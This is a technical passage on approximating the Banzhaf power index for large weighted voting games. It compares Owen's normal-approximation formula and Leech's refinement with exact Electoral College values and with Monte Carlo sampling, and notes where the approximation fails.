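A large company can have thousands of shareholders with large and irregular holdings, too many for meet-in-the-middle and with weights too large for a table. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed an approximation for such cases in the 1970s, and Samuel Merrill published a similar one for the Banzhaf value in 1982. If every other voter tosses a coin, the total weight of those who join has mean μ, half the sum of their weights, and variance σ², a quarter of the sum of their squared weights. With many voters, this total is approximately normal, so

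β_i ≈ Φ((q − 1/2 − μ)/σ) − Φ((q − w_i − 1/2 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The halves adjust for weights that are whole numbers.

The table compares the formula with Matsui and Matsui's exact values for the Electoral College. The fourth column gives the number of random coalitions at which a Monte Carlo estimate's standard error equals the formula's error.

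| Electoral votes | Exact value | Normal formula | Equivalent draws | Formula after splitting on the largest other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.4665 | 0.4732 | 5,500 | 0.4708 |
| 33 | 0.2596 | 0.2705 | 1,600 | 0.2603 |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0237 | 30,000 | 0.0230 |

All three estimates are too high. The largest state casts its 54 votes as a bloc, which makes the distribution of the total flatter in the middle than a normal curve. Leech reports that Owen's method is least accurate in such cases, where a few members have much larger weights than the rest.

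His remedy is to enumerate every coalition of the few largest voters, apply the normal formula to the remaining voters each time, and average the results. The last column of the table shows the result of doing this for a single large state, which takes two normal calculations instead of one. For the state with 33 votes, the error falls from 0.0109 to 0.0007. Sampling would need about 350,000 draws to match that. Enumerating the ten largest voters takes 1,024 calculations per player, however many voters there are.

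The formula is most accurate when there are many small voters, which is also when sampling needs the most draws. In a majority vote with 10,001 equal voters, sampling needs 1.24 million draws to reach a relative standard error of 1%, whereas the formula is off by about 0.001%.

The normal approximation can also be badly wrong, with no indication of the error. For Luxembourg in the 1958 Council of Ministers, it gives a value of 0.077 instead of 0, because a smooth curve ignores that all the other weights are even. Sampling would return exactly 0. In the unanimity game with 30 players, the approximation is 47 times too high, because a normal curve fits poorly so far from the mean. More computing time does not reduce these errors unless the user enumerates more voters. Sampling error shrinks as draws are added, and the sample also gives a confidence interval.

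In *A Heuristic Approximation Method for the Banzhaf Index for Voting Games*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings apply a normal approximation separately to each coalition size and extend it to rules with several quotas. Their average error was 15% with one quota and 30% with five. This error probably comes partly from treating a coalition's members as independent draws from the list of weights. Because no player can join twice, the total weight of a coalition with half the players has only about half the variance that this treatment assumes. For a player with a value of 0.1, Monte Carlo sampling gives a relative standard error of 15% with about 400 random coalitions, and checking several quotas makes each draw only slightly slower.
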